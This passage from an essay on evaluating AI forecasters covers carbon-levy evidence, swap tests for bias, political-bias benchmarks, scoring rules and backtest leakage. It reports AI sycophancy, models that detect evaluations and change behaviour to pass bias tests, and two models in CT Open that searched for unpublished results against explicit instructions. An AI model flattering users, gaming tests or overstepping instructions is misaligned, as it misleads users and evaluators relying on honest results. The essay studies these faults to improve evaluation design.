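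*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) applies a different statistical method to road transport in Europe, where earlier researchers had found ten falls of between 8% and 26%. The two methods largely agree on when and where the biggest falls happened. This supports the earlier search for falls more than the choice of causes, because agreement about the date of a fall doesn't show which of several policies caused it.

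Many studies of a single policy compare the change in emissions where the policy applied with the change elsewhere. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) lists reasons why this comparison can mislead. Firms may react when a government announces a levy, years before they pay it. Production may move to the regions that serve as the comparison, which raises emissions there and makes the levy look more effective than it was. Some effects also arrive long after the study ends.

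### When past effects carry over

The average effect of past carbon-pricing schemes can be a poor guide to a new one. China's pilot schemes charged less than $8 a tonne and cut emissions by an estimated 13.1%. The European Union's trading system averaged $20 a tonne and cut them by 7.3%, and British Columbia's tax averaged $18 and cut them by 5.4%. Across all the schemes, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found that location explained the differences much better than price did. A predictor trained only on these prices and cuts might forecast that a higher price would reduce emissions less.

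The likely explanation is that cutting emissions was cheaper in China. Suppose firms everywhere make any cut that costs less than the carbon price. In one country, 10% of emissions would cost under €8 a tonne to eliminate. In another, firms made those cheap cuts years ago, and the next 5% of emissions would cost between €8 and €20 a tonne. A price of €8 then cuts emissions by 10% in the first country, while a price of €20 cuts them by 5% in the second. Yet raising the price in either country would never increase emissions.

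*Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* (Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats, 2025) fits with this. It studied 121 countries and found that higher carbon taxes and permit prices reduce emissions, after allowing for growth, urbanisation and the energy mix.

LawZero's design depends on finding rules of this kind. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to weigh causal models that describe each variable as a function of its causes plus some randomness. These models also assume that the same underlying facts and mechanisms can explain evidence from many contexts. If so, the predictor can apply the firms' rule to a new country and change only the costs, but the forecast fails if firms there follow a different rule. The OECD (2025) notes that carbon pricing has not consistently cut electricity emissions in developing countries, partly because prices were too low. Stechemesser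 and colleagues suggest that the lack of competitive electricity markets in some of these countries is another reason. A state-owned power company that passes its costs to the treasury, for example, may not respond to a carbon price at all.

The Lucas critique, that people adapt when policy changes, could make a large difference to a forecast for the levy. Suppose drivers cut their fuel use by 0.8% for every 1% rise they expect in its average price over the life of their next car. In the past, price rises soon faded, so a 10% rise led drivers to expect an average increase of only 2%, and they cut their fuel use by 1.6%. An economist who studied those years would predict the same cut from a levy that added 10% to the price. But drivers would cut their use by 8% if they believed the levy was permanent, and by about 4% if they thought there was an even chance that the next parliament would repeal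 it almost immediately.

In this example, the 0.8% response is stable, unlike the response the economist measured. To forecast the levy's effect, the predictor needs to estimate what drivers believe about the levy's future, a latent statement that it cannot infer from fuel sales alone. Some evidence suggests that such beliefs matter in practice. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite studies in which a rise in a carbon tax reduced emissions more than an equal rise in the market price of fuel. Drivers often have good reason to doubt that a levy will last. Australia, for example, repealed its carbon tax two years after introducing it.

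### A range for a new levy

The running question is whether a levy of €80 a tonne, starting in 2028, will make national emissions in 2035 at least 5% lower than they would otherwise have been. The corrected average reduction across past schemes is 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.6% to 8.1%. That interval covers only uncertainty about the average. Individual schemes ranged from about 4% to 15% after the correction, and a new one could fall anywhere in that range or outside it, so "yes" is not almost certain even though the whole interval is above 5%.

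The required cut also depends on the levy's coverage. If the levy applies to 70% of national emissions, it has to cut those by about 7.1% to reduce the national total by 5%. Some past studies measured plants or sectors that paid for their emissions, while others measured whole cities or regions, so an evaluator has to check which emissions each study's percentage refers to.

The price is higher than most past carbon prices. The median in the reviewed evidence was $12 a tonne, and fewer than ten studies looked at schemes averaging more than $30. Research on fuel prices offers a partial check. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, so the levy would add about 18 cents to the price, or about 11% if petrol costs €1.70 a litre. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues report that a 1% rise in fuel prices reduces consumption by between 0.31% and 0.85% in the long run, which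 implies a cut of roughly 3% to 9% in petrol use. Coal power would probably fall more, because the levy would raise the cost of coal by a much larger percentage.

One way to combine this evidence is to describe a few possible outcomes of the levy and give each a weight. The weights and spreads below are illustrative judgements, and another evaluator could defend different ones.

| Possibility | Weight | Average cut in covered emissions | Standard deviation | Chance of a 5% national cut |
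|---|---|---|---|---|
| The levy works about as well as past schemes | 50% | 7% | 4 points | 49% |
| Overlapping policies or fear of repeal weaken it | 25% | 3% | 2 points | 2% |
| The high price and seven years of operation strengthen it | 25% | 12% | 5 points | 83% |

The weighted answer is 46%, and the 90% range for the national cut runs from about zero to 12%. If the levy covered all emissions, the answer would rise to 62%. Someone who thought repeal likely would swap the weights of the top two rows and answer 34%.

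A ministry that received only the 46% figure could not tell which of these judgements the figure depended on. It should also ask the evaluator for the table, so that anyone who disagrees with the answer can point to a particular weight and say what evidence would change it. For instance, a credible promise from the opposition to keep the levy would justify moving weight away from the middle row.

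## Testing whether the answers are impartial

A chatbot biased towards the levy could produce a table of weights like the one above in which every row sounds reasonable. One way to detect this bias is a swap test, which involves asking the same question twice with one detail changed and comparing the answers. The test needs no access to the system's training, so a doctor or a journalist can run it on any model they can query.

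### Changing one detail at a time

The tester starts with a fixed file of evidence and a precise question, then makes a copy that changes only one detail, such as the name of a trial's sponsor. The tester should put each version in a new conversation, because a model that sees both can make its answers match. A language model's answers also vary between runs, so the tester should ask each version several times and average the results.

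Changes in probability are best measured in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), instead of percentage points. Evidence that doubles the odds moves a probability from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. Both are changes of 0.69 in log-odds, although the second is much smaller in percentage points.

In an invented example, four files describe different lung drugs, each with one positive trial. The tester changes only the sponsor.

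| File | University sponsor | Manufacturer sponsor | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | −0.54 |
| B | 60% | 45% | −0.61 |
| C | 35% | 25% | −0.48 |
| D | 90% | 82% | −0.68 |

On average, naming the manufacturer lowers the log-odds by 0.58, which cuts the odds by about 44%. If repeated runs of an identical file differ by only about 0.1, chance is unlikely to explain this shift. The tester should also average the absolute values of the shifts. Otherwise, a model that favoured manufacturers in half the files and universities in the other half could appear to have no bias.

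The same method works for other details, but each needs its own benchmark, which is the shift a well-informed judge would make.

| Detail changed | Warranted shift |
|---|---|
| Wording, language or order of the evidence | None |
| Statement replaced by its negation | None, after subtracting the answer from 100% |
| The user's hopes or politics | None |
| Party that proposed the levy | Small, if the file covers how long the levy is likely to last |
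| Country that introduces the levy | Possibly large, because costs and electricity markets differ |
| Sponsor of the trial | Depends on how reliable each kind of sponsor has been |

When asked about a statement and its negation, a model might give a 60% chance that a drug saves at least 50 ml of lung capacity and a 55% chance that it doesn't. The second answer implies a 45% chance for the original statement, a shift of 0.61 in log-odds. Such a model tends to agree with whatever statement it receives, so a manufacturer could get a more favorable answer through wording alone.

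### When the sponsor's name should change the answer

A sponsor's name is evidence about how reliable a study is. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes, for example, that systematic reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. An evaluator should therefore take the lung trial's sponsor into account, but it would be partial if it dismissed every company trial. We can't tell whether a shift of 0.58 is suspicious until we know how much of it the sponsors' records justify.

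Researchers could look up 100 university trials and 100 manufacturer trials of similar drugs, all with positive results, and check which of the drugs later turned out to work. If 77 of the university's drugs worked and 70 of the manufacturers' did, the warranted shift is

ln(70 ÷ 30) − ln(77 ÷ 23) ≈ −0.36.

This comparison reflects both the ways companies make their drugs look better and any skill they have in choosing which drugs to test. The model shifted by 0.58, so 0.22 is left unexplained. If the fair answer is 70%, an extra shift of 0.22 lowers the model's answer to 65%.

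100 trials of each kind are too few to show that the model is biased. The 95% confidence interval for the warranted shift runs from −0.99 to 0.27, which easily includes −0.58. Researchers would need nearly 900 trials of each kind to show that the gap was not chance. To find that many, they would have to pool trials from many diseases, which would make the record less relevant to lung disease. The figure from Lundh and colleagues for how often sponsored trials succeed doesn't help much either, since it fits a warranted shift of anything from about −0.8 to +0.5.

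Another approach is to make the sponsor's name matter less. If the file includes the original trial plan and every patient's results, the evaluator can check whether the company switched endpoints or left patients out. The name then provides less extra information, so a large shift in the answer when the name changes is harder to justify.

The same comparison of shifts with outcomes is easier in laboratory biology, where many hypotheses have known answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 96,000 of them, such as whether a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in cancer cells. A model reads up to 16 related results one at a time and states a new probability after each. A slope then compares the model's shifts in log-odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to have support. A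 slope of 1 means the shifts are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacts. For the invented sponsor test, the equivalent figure would be 0.36 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.6.

Igoe and colleagues report that models overreact to evidence and that the order of the results affects their answers, even though it shouldn't. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking hypotheses. Given a supported hypothesis and an unsupported one, they rated the supported one higher about three times in four. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that they scored no better overall than a forecaster who always answered 50%.

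The team improved a smaller open model by training it with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The best version had an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecaster. The evidence in this test consists of laboratory readings rather than sponsors' claims, so the method could be used to test how models react to sponsors, but these results don't show how they react.

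### Telling users what they want to hear

Chatbots often agree with their users or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. A tester could check for it by sending the same file on the carbon levy twice, opening once with "I campaign for the climate" and once with "I run a haulage firm". If the model gives the levy a 60% chance of meeting its target in the first case and 30% in the second, its answer has shifted by 1.25 in natural log-odds. None of that shift is warranted, because the user's job is not evidence about emissions.

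Testers have to choose these lines carefully, because some contain evidence. The answer should change slightly if a doctor mentions that 20 of her patients improved on the lung drug, which is weak evidence, but not if she mentions that she owns shares in the manufacturer.

Bengio and colleagues treat sycophancy as an existing example of misalignment, citing a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. Sharma's team tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all five. They also found that people sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one, so training on human approval can reward flattery. The assistants are several generations old, so the results don't measure how large the problem is now.

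OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a newer test that comes close to swapping the user's opinion. The test covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. A second model grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased. It checks whether the reply dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the tested model's own, covers only one side, or refuses to engage without good reason.

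The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Replies stayed close to objective when the question was neutral or slightly slanted. Angry questions made replies more biased, and angry liberal questions had the largest effect.

These scores measure tone, framing and coverage, so a chatbot could get a perfect score while giving both the campaigner and the haulage firm a false figure for emissions. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, questioned whether the test matches OpenAI's claims about objectivity. His title seems to describe what the test measures more accurately than those claims do.

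OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask about politics. If one reply in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all replies would equal 10% of the political ones.

### Balance between political sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to pairs of requests in which the user wants help with opposite political sides. One request might be for an argument for the Democrats' health policy and the other for the Republicans'. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

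| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The choice of grader probably made little difference, even though Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to grade its own products. When OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. A bigger problem is that some models ran with the instructions their makers add to every conversation and others ran without them. Anthropic found that such instructions can change the results noticeably.

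Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate as well as balanced, but this test measures only balance. It also covers mainly American politics and stops after one reply.

Independent testers got less flattering results in 2026. For The Washington Post, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put more than two dozen political questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* gives these shares for four of the models:

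| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that even Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab built on "conservative principles", gave purely left-leaning answers half the time. OpenAI told the Post that it could not reproduce the findings. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way. The 30-word limit does leave little room for a second side, but Gemini included one under the same limit.

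Grok did well in Anthropic's test, but a later version rarely gave both sides in the Post's test. The tasks also differed, and a chatbot that argues equally well for whichever side a user requests can still take a side when asked a direct question. Neither test checks whether the arguments are true.

Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This error rate doesn't measure partiality, because careless errors would favour both sides about equally. A tester would also have to count how many errors helped each party.

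None of these tests checks whether the probability a model gives that a policy will work changes when a different party is behind it. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can judge the levy fairly would have to run that test themselves.

### American rules on neutral AI

The United States government requires the language models it buys to be impartial. President Donald Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements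 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order applies only to AI that the government buys. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and update their procedures by March 2026. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as a summary of the model's training and risks, and for a way to report bad outputs. They may also request the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of political prompts. The guidance sets no pass mark, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

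The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has since drafted a contract clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that a revised draft in June dropped the reference to DEI after protests from industry. The revised draft also gave sellers written notice and a chance to fix problems before they become liable for the cost of removing a model. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). Its guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

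The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the proposed contract terms vague and hard to implement, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). It argued that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and that contracts should require only commercially reasonable efforts.

In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) objects to the order's idea of neutrality. She argues that the administration presents its own ideology as objectivity and treats anti-discrimination work as political interference. She cites a hospital algorithm that assigned Black patients half as much care as equally sick White patients.

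The order gives its own example of an image generator that changed the race of popes and America's founders. Both sides are therefore complaining about systems that got something wrong, and a tester can check for either error without deciding whose politics is neutral. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital algorithm's bias by comparing its risk scores with patients' actual health. A swap test on race would have missed the bias because the algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted health costs as a stand-in for need. I think the government should specify checks against known facts rather than name a dogma, because a contractor could then find out in advance whether its model passes.

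### Whether neutrality is possible

Schaul writes that many scholars think political neutrality is impossible, because even a middle position is a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. When the Post asked AI models whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, only Gemini gave arguments for conquest as well as against it. Treating that question as open is a political choice. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values we care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

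Defenders of neutrality can cite users' preferences, although people can agree that an answer sounds fair when it is wrong. Andrew Hall of Stanford and his colleagues showed AI answers to 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that instructions could move many models towards a more neutral stance that more users trusted.

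Hall distinguishes factual questions, such as the speed of light, from most political ones, where people have to add their values to the facts. The levy raises both kinds. Neutrality has a clear meaning when the question is whether the levy will cut emissions by 5%. Changing the party should not move the probability by more than the evidence warrants. But no swap test can identify a neutral answer to whether the levy is fair to rural drivers. A system can describe the competing views on fairness, but it still has to decide which to include.

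### When equal treatment makes the answers worse

Equal treatment can mean giving a claim the same probability whoever makes it, or approving both parties' claims equally often. An accurate judge can't always approve them equally often. Suppose each party makes 100 claims about the levy, and 70 of one party's claims are true but only 50 of the other's. To approve 60 from each, a judge who knew the truth would have to reject ten true claims from the more accurate party and accept ten false ones from the other.

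Some tests of balance give a chatbot a higher score when it presents evidence of similar strength for both sides of an argument. The chatbot can then raise its score by padding the weaker case or holding back part of the stronger one. That may be acceptable when a student asks for help preparing a debate, but it would mislead a ministry that wants to know whether a levy will work.

A swap test can reward an AI for ignoring the parties' track records if the tester always expects a shift of zero. In the example, a claim from the more accurate party has a 70% chance of being true before anyone examines it, compared with 50% for a claim from the other, so swapping the names should shift the AI's answer by 0.85 in log-odds. A parliament might still decide that an official evaluator should ignore party names, because voters wouldn't trust it otherwise. This would make the evaluator somewhat less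 accurate, but the parliament could reduce that loss by supplying the data behind each claim.

An evaluator that answers 50% to everything would pass every swap test that expects no shift. It would also pass the negation test, since its two answers always add up to 100%.

### How a system with a stake could pass

Developers can train a model on the same kinds of questions that testers use. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train its models as well as test them. Such training may remove the bias, or it may only teach the model to recognize the test. Testers should therefore keep some of their pairs secret and write new ones regularly. They also need to repeat the tests as developers update their models. During the 2024 American election campaign, researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025).

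A capable model might also detect that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test before. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and they warn that a system's stated outputs may not reveal its goals. If a model received two files in the same hour that were identical except for the sponsor, that would be an obvious clue. Spreading the files out among ordinary requests makes the test harder to detect, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way when a health service is about to spend money based on its answer.

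Even a perfectly disguised swap test would not detect biases that affect both versions equally. Suppose a model's training gave it a stake in drugs succeeding, whoever makes them, so that it always adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success. If the fair answers are 77% for the university's drug and 70% for the manufacturer's, it reports 85% and 79%. The difference is still 0.36 in log-odds, exactly what the sponsors' records justify, so the sponsor test does not detect the bias. The negation test would not detect it either if the model lowered its log-odds that the drug fails by the same amount. Detecting this bias requires comparing the answers with how the drugs turned out.

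## Checking answers against what happens

Only about 70% of the drugs to which such an overoptimistic model gives a 79% chance of working will actually work, so anyone who records its answers and later compares them with the results can find the bias. The same records show whether a predictor is accurate enough to be worth consulting.

### Why honest answers score best

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't:

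Brier = (p − y)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a trial of the lung drug a 60% chance of success scores 0.16 if it succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. Testers average the score over many questions, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

This is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of success is q but reports p. The score they should expect is

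q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

They can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if they report what they believe. Reporting 80% when they believe 60% adds 0.04 to the expected score.

Some scoring rules that look just as sensible reward exaggeration. If a tester used the plain distance between p and y as the penalty, someone who believed a claim was 60% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

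The logarithmic score is also proper. It is ln(p) if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false, and higher scores are better. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. Giving a false claim a probability of 99% results in a Brier score of 0.98, and giving it 99.99% results in 0.9998, which is barely worse. The logarithmic scores for the same mistakes are −4.6 and −9.2. The logarithmic rule is therefore better at discouraging false certainty, but a single wrong answer of 100% scores negative infinity, which no number of correct answers can offset. Under either rule, honest answers are sure to get the best expected score only if they don't affect the outcome.

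### What a score is made of

Suppose an evaluator rates 100 claims. It gives 50 of them an 80% chance, and 35 of those come true. It gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 15 come true. Its average Brier score is 0.22, which we can split into three parts:

Brier = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Half of the claims came true, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the score of someone who gives every claim the base rate. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies. Claims rated 80% came true 70% of the time, and claims rated 20% came true 30% of the time, so it is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution shows how well the evaluator separated true claims from false ones. The frequencies of 70% and 30% are each 20 points from the overall 50%, so it is 0.2² = 0.04. The total is

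0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22.

Anyone can correct the miscalibration afterwards by reading "80%" as 70% and "20%" as 30%, which would improve the score to 0.21. Resolution is harder to improve because doing so requires better evidence or judgement.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. If only one claim in ten comes true, someone who answers 10% every time scores 0.09, which looks far better than the evaluator's 0.22 but takes no skill. The Brier skill score corrects for this by measuring how much a forecaster improves on always answering the base rate. The evaluator's skill score is 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.25, or 12%, and the base-rate guesser's is zero.

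### How many results it takes

The evaluator in this example is better than a base-rate guesser, but a short test could easily miss that. It scores either 0.04 or 0.64 on each question, while the guesser always scores 0.25. Its average lead of 0.03 is small compared with those swings. On 100 such questions, it would finish behind the guesser about 12% of the time. A tester would need about 660 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant lead. Correcting the evaluator's overconfidence first would reduce that to about 165.

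Showing that a system beats a strong competitor takes even more questions. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposed benchmark for AI forecasters, the possible lead over the price in a busy prediction market is only about 0.01 to 0.03. If the market price always implies a 50% chance and the AI correctly gives 60%, the AI's lead is 0.01, and a tester would need about 750 questions to detect it.

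These figures assume that the questions are independent. Five questions about the same lung trial provide much less evidence than five questions about different trials, because one bad drug can determine the answers to every question about its trial.

### Setting up a fair test

The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. For the lung drug, the tester would write the question from the trial's registered plan and publish the evaluator's answer, with a timestamp, before the sponsor sees any results. Lung specialists should answer the same question on the same day from the same file. The tester should also record the prediction given by a simple base rate, the success rate of earlier phase 3 trials in lung disease, because a doctor might as well use that rate if the evaluator doesn't predict better than it does.

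The tester also has to fix the list of trials in advance and follow up every one. Suppose 100 trials start and half succeed, but sponsors publish all 50 successes and only 25 of the failures. An evaluator that gives every trial a 67% chance would look well calibrated on the published trials, even though the true success rate is 50%.

### How backtests mislead

A phase 3 trial can take years, so developers often use backtests, in which a model is asked to predict events that have already happened. The main danger is leakage, where the model has access to the outcome it is supposed to predict. Even a little leakage can inflate the score. A model with no other information about drugs that has memorized the results of 12% of the trials, and answers 50% for the rest, gets a Brier score of 0.22, which is as good as the evaluator above.

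Results can leak through training data or web searches, for example when a page keeps its original date after someone updates it. The choice of questions can also leak information, because someone who writes questions in 2026 about 2025 will tend to pick events that turned out to matter.

Repeated backtesting can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes forecasting startups rerunning their systems on snapshots of past data to see which instructions work best. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but the best version's score partly reflects luck. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions, and luck moves each version's Brier score by about 0.01, the best will typically look almost 0.02 better than it is, which is as large as many real leads over a market.

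*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to keep leaks out of a test of predictions about clinical trials. The platform runs four rounds a year. Participants submit predictions before a three-month window opens, and the platform scores only trials whose results first become public during that window. Language models and a separate search system look for any earlier mention of results, including in press releases, blogs and financial statements.

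The team then searched Embase, a private medical database, for earlier results from the trials that had passed, and found none. A researcher also spent two to four hours searching for early results from each of 50 randomly chosen trials, and found none for 49 of them. The lead investigator of the other trial had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn, and the poster seemed to show some of the results, so the team dropped that trial.

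Models may also look for leaks. Two of the smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested spent much of their search budget looking for unpublished results, despite explicit instructions not to.

### Clinical trials

CT Open's published results are unusually careful backtests on two sets of trials from 2025. The winter set has 605 questions on 314 trials, and the summer set has 857 questions on 240 trials. Most questions ask whether a drug did significantly better than its comparator on a particular measure, and others ask whether a trial met its endpoint. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so guessing scores 50%. The first column gives the score of the better of two simple statistical models, which Wang and colleagues trained on details of past trials such as phase and enrolment.

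| Question | Simple model | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the comparator, winter | 64% | 71% | 69% |
| Beat the comparator, summer | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Met the endpoint, winter | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| Met the endpoint, summer | 68% | 58% | 58% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the simple models remain competitive. I put more weight on the first two rows, where the language models lead by 5 to 7 points, because those rows cover about 470 and 660 questions, while the endpoint rows cover only about 80 and 150. Even the larger samples contain less information than their question counts suggest. The summer set has between three and four questions per trial, and if scores within a trial had a correlation of 0.5, its 857 questions would provide as much information as about 375 independent ones.

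Claude Opus 4.5 may have seen some of the winter results in training, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why it did worse relative to the other models in the summer. Their results don't establish this. Claude's endpoint score fell by 22 points between the two sets, but the score of GPT-5, which they did not flag as contaminated, fell by 19, so the summer questions may just have been harder.

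Giving the models the results of about 15 similar past trials helped a little in some cases. A common mistake was finding the right precedent but missing how it differed from the trial in question. For a trial called MIRACLE, one small model found a comparable trial, MARVEL, but failed to account for MIRACLE enrolling the patients MARVEL had excluded. The same mistake is possible with the lung drug if earlier trials excluded patients on oxygen.

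CT Open doesn't compare the models with human specialists. It scores their choices instead of their probabilities, so a doctor can't learn from it whether a drug that a model rates at 70% has a 70% chance of success. The first live round closed to entries at the end of May 2026, and results are due in September.

Better evidence comes from predicting events in hospital. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) cut off old intensive-care records partway through each patient's stay and asked what would happen next, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator. They trained an open model to give probabilities, using the logarithmic score as its reward. On 500 new questions, its Brier score improved from 0.199 to 0.145. Always giving the base rate scored 0.200, so the model showed almost no skill before this training.

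GPT-5 scored 0.146 without such training, so the method brought a cheaper model up to the level of a good general one. The 500 questions probably come from only about 50 hospital stays, since each stay produced almost ten questions. Turtel and colleagues also work for a company that sells this kind of training. Predicting that a very ill patient will need a ventilator is also a different task from predicting whether a drug would have prevented that need.

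### News and markets

The best-known comparison of AI with expert forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its human standard is "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. *Foresight Arena* reports that in ForecastBench's 2024 results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, members of the public 0.121, and the best language model without access to crowd forecasts 0.136.

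The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means the test found no clear difference but did not show that there is none.

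Half of the overall score comes from questions about data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, where computers have a big advantage because they can look things up quickly. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often involve one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on these market and forecasting-site questions, the first AI to do so.

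Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. People and machines answered different questions at different times, so the institute has to adjust for the differences statistically. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable every year, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

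ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than that price. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters, which is needed because if 500 forecasters were all exactly as good as the price, about a dozen would seem significantly better by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Their parity on these questions may therefore mean mostly that both stay close to a good price. A doctor asking about the lung drug will rarely have such a price to start from.

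The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions during the same season. The score compares the probabilities each team gave to the actual outcomes. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots scored −20 against the professionals, which is roughly like giving the true outcome a 45% chance when the professionals gave it 55%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots' score had risen to −1.25 by spring 2026 and −0.26 by the summer.

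The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about ±6 points, so a modest lead for either side is still possible. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12. Someone who picks a forecasting system at random is therefore likely to get one much worse than the headline result suggests.

In September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to everyone. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, had already compared earlier successes of this kind to exhibition matches. Even so, these results and the two benchmarks together are strong evidence that the best systems now forecast the news about as well as very good people.

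Not every chatbot forecasts well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed in October or November 2025. The models saw only the question and the rules for settling it. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a Brier score of 0.227, compared with 0.240 for always giving the base rate. With only 300 questions, a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

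Nel reports a very poor score of 0.433 for GPT-5.2, probably because the model misinterpreted the prompt. It was supposed to give the probability that the answer was "yes", but it seems to have given its confidence in its own answer, so a confident and correct "no" counted as a bad mistake. The published figures imply that it answered "no" more than 200 times, yet it gave a probability below 50% only once. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, since its stated confidence averaged 80% and it was right 65% of the time. Anyone testing an evaluator on drug questions should check for this mix-up before drawing conclusions from its score.

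### Results of experiments

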